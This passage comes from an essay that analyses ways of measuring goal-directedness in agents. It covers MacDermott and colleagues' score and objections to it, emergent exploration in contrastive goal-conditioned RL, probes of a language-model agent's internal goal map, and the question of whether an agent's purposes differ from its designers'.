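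Now the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The paper doubts that the proof about zero influence covers this case, since the mouse's moves do affect its path. The doubt is reasonable, but the definition still gives zero. All moves lead to the same utility, so the model gives them equal probability at every level of rationality. If the researcher also records which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always enters from the left can score log 2 for the goal of entering from the left. The score depends on what the researcher records, as the paper says, but the two scores are for different goals.

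**Granularity.** The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When two descriptions of a goal differ only in detail, it is hard to tell which one the agent is pursuing. This objection is much stronger than the other three, and one of MacDermott and colleagues' own theorems supports it. Suppose an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one. If researchers allow every possible utility function over each outcome, the score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as the score for the later one. An agent working towards a result next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed towards the result tomorrow that leads to it, so researchers can't tell from the score which one it ultimately cares about.

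A researcher can test descriptions of the mouse's intention by changing the circumstances, such as by swapping the cheese for a different piece or feeding the mouse first. Each test distinguishes between some descriptions, but no finite series of tests distinguishes between all of them. If no possible test could separate two descriptions, someone who follows Dennett can say that there is nothing left to find out, while a realist would have to look inside the mouse to decide between them.

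In another case, two mice each try to predict the other's move, which can make the calculation intractable. This problem matters less for skill-discovery agents, most of which act alone.

A score can depend on the choice of variables, goals and starting states without being arbitrary. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame agree on the speed. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, so the two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. The paper itself says that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The remaining dispute is whether one choice of variables is the right one, and researchers probably can't settle that from behaviour alone.

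### One goal and a lot of exploring

Liu and colleagues' robot-arm agent explored widely, even though they gave it only one goal while it gathered experience. Before it had ever succeeded, it flipped the lid of a box in one task and pushed a block far away in a random direction in another. The researchers had expected the method to explore badly, because an agent that has never reached its goal has no sound estimate of how to get there.

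The agent learns a vector φ(s, a) that describes taking action a in state s, and a vector ψ(s′) that describes a possible later state. Training makes the product φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) large if s′ came later and small if s′ is another state from the agent's stored experience. The agent tends to choose actions with a large φ(s, a) · ψ(g), where g is the goal. When Liu and colleagues replaced the product with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together, the agent no longer explored effectively, but they couldn't explain why.

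Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found an explanation. Suppose training makes φ(s, a) match the average ψ of the states that follow. Preferring a large φ(s, a) · ψ(g) then amounts to maximising the discounted sum of

r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

over the states ahead. The agent acts as if it earned a reward for visiting states that resemble the goal, although nobody wrote such a reward.

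This implicit reward changes as the agent learns. All vectors have length 1, so the resemblance ranges from 1 (identical) to −1 (opposite). At first the vectors are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. But training only compares states with one another, so whatever their vectors share cancels out. If they all share a component of size c in the goal's direction, only 1 − c² of their squared length is left for telling states apart (0.36 for c = 0.8, and 1 for c = 0). Training therefore shrinks the shared component, and the states the agent has visited stop resembling the goal. Unvisited states still resemble it, so the agent goes there next. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful path come to resemble the goal, and the agent keeps returning.

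Bastankhah and colleagues proved that the resemblance falls to zero under simplified conditions, then tested the explanation in several ways:

- **No neural networks.** They stored a separate vector for each state in a table and ran the agent on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Before the first success, the states it visited most came to resemble the goal least. Afterwards the pattern reversed.
- **No vectors.** They replaced the vectors, which had 16 numbers each, with a separate resemblance score for every pair of states. The agent then needed about 100 times as many samples and rarely succeeded. With so few numbers per state, changing one vector affects its resemblance to many other states at once. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that these compact, or *low-rank*, representations drive the exploration, and that neural networks aren't necessary for it.
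- **A false goal.** They gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and often made a detour to the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal.
- **A room to avoid.** They gave a whole room the opposite vector. The agent avoided it and found other routes to the goal.
- **A new start.** They moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training. It went to the nearest area that resembled the goal, even when it could have reached the goal itself by a shorter path.

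The last result fits another argument in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that an agent's goal can depend partly on its surroundings. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. This agent similarly looks for whatever resembles the goal on its own map.

Bastankhah and colleagues recreated the case of the absent cheese by giving the agent without neural networks an imaginary goal, a random vector that matched no state in the maze. The agent explored broadly and eventually covered the whole maze. By then no state resembled the goal, and the agent wandered at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give the agent a score of zero for reaching this goal, since nothing it did could affect the outcome, even though the goal vector had guided its exploration. An impossible goal doesn't always lead to broad exploration. In an earlier experiment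 by Liu and colleagues, an agent with neural networks seemed to head for such a goal, then got stuck and explored rather little.

Coverage can be a poor guide to what such an agent is trying to do. Bastankhah and colleagues compared one with an agent rewarded for novelty as well as for reaching the goal. In one version of the maze, they added a coordinate that changed at random whenever the agent was in the bottom-left room. In another, they added a third dimension in which the agent could move freely but never needed to. The table shows the share of cells each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

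| Maze | Novelty-seeking agent | Single-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 82% | 90% |
| With a random coordinate in one room | 91% | 36% |
| With an unnecessary dimension | 65% | 40% |

With the random coordinate, 275 of the 371 cells are in the bottom-left room, and an agent can collect many of them by staying there. The novelty-seeking agent had the higher coverage because the noise distracted it, and it spent two to four times as long in that room.

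The false-goal and avoided-room experiments come much closer to showing intention in the strong sense than any distance score does, because the agent went somewhere else when researchers changed what it treated as its goal. In the neural-network version, however, a separate policy network chooses the moves, so changing the vectors presumably worked by changing what that network learned. That result doesn't show that an already trained agent would change course if someone edited its goal.

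Even if the agent intends to reach its goal, it is harder to say that it intends to explore. Nothing in it represents the aim of visiting new places. It leaves old places because their vectors have stopped resembling the goal's, which happens because the shared component was useless for telling states apart. One could reply that someone looking for lost keys intends to check each drawer, and that the falling resemblance works like a belief that the keys aren't there. Bastankhah and colleagues compare it to a belief about where the goal is. Exploration would then be a means of finding one place, and an observer who inferred from the coverage that the agent wanted to go everywhere would be wrong about its goal.

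### Reading goals from a network's activity

Bastankhah and colleagues knew which vector stood for the goal because they had supplied it. In most networks, researchers have to find out what the internal activity represents. They often train a *probe*, a small classifier meant to detect specific information in that activity.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. A probe could recover an approximate map of the agent's and goal's positions from the model's activity before it started reasoning. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. Judged by behaviour alone, these moves would be evidence that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, but they may be sensible moves based on a mistaken map. Some would fit the recovered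 map by chance, though, because a map with the goal in the wrong place makes some wrong moves right.

The recovered map may also differ from the one the model uses. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves were optimal 87% of the time on the real grid but 83% on the recovered map, so the probe probably missed or distorted some of the model's information about the grid. Altering the activity in a single layer, at positions like those the probe had read, didn't change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it answers. The first of these changes is close to giving the model a different grid. The probe therefore found information about the goal, but the experiments don't show that the representation it found caused the moves.

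In behavioural tests where the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the goal in its instructions wasn't the only influence on its behaviour.

The labels used to train a probe also limit what it can show. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) defines a policy as more goal-directed if it is more likely to result from optimising a reward than from picking a policy at random. A further version compares sparse rewards, which are near zero almost everywhere, with ordinary ones. To apply the idea to language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of a model on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token of text and others on only one or ten random tokens. A classifier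 learned to tell these copies apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the one-token and every-token copies.

The classifier clearly detected something about training, but it's much less clear that it detected goal-directedness, since learning from one random token doesn't obviously give a model a more distant goal. In the four rooms, a single reward in the top-right corner is sparse, unlike the reward e(s′) − e(s), but both can teach an agent the same route. A classifier that recognised sparse training would call only the agent with the single reward goal-directed, so the label could mislead.

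Failing to find a goal inside a network is equally hard to interpret. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and the paper concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion is too strong, because networks can compute the same thing with very different weights, which makes raw weights unusually hard to interpret, and because sorting points into two classes is hardly pursuing an outcome. The result is still a good reason not to expect one probe to recognise the same goal in every network.

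### The designer's purpose and the agent's

Internal evidence is especially important for agents with intrinsic rewards, because a person wrote the reward. METRA's designers wanted skills that spread out, which explains why the skills exist but doesn't show that the agent shares this purpose, although it might. Similarly, a dog trained to fetch a ball may well want the ball, but the trainer's purpose doesn't show that it does.

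One way to separate the agent's purposes from its designers' is to ask what would happen if someone changed the reward after training. A finished METRA policy would behave as before, because it no longer uses the reward. Changing the skill vector z would redirect it, but the researchers' program supplies z. By this test, the purpose of going far again belongs mainly to the designers and the training process. Someone who follows Dennett could still attribute that purpose to the agent, wherever it came from, if doing so improved predictions. But "its designers trained it to go far" often predicts the same behaviour.

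Bastankhah and colleagues contrast hand-written rewards for novelty with their agent's implicit reward, which nobody added or tuned. This makes the designers less directly responsible for the exploration. But they still chose how the vectors learn, the vectors' fixed length and the goal itself, so the lack of a written reward for exploring doesn't make exploration the agent's own purpose.

The eigenpurposes of 2016 and 2017 came from the agent's own experience. On the ring, the agent followed policies it had already computed, so replacing an eigenpurpose would have changed nothing until it computed new ones. In the Atari games, the agent consulted the eigenpurpose before every action, so replacing it would have redirected the agent immediately. By this causal test, the Atari agent has the better claim to a purpose of its own. But it was guided by a preferred direction of change on the screen,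 which falls short of representing where it would end up.
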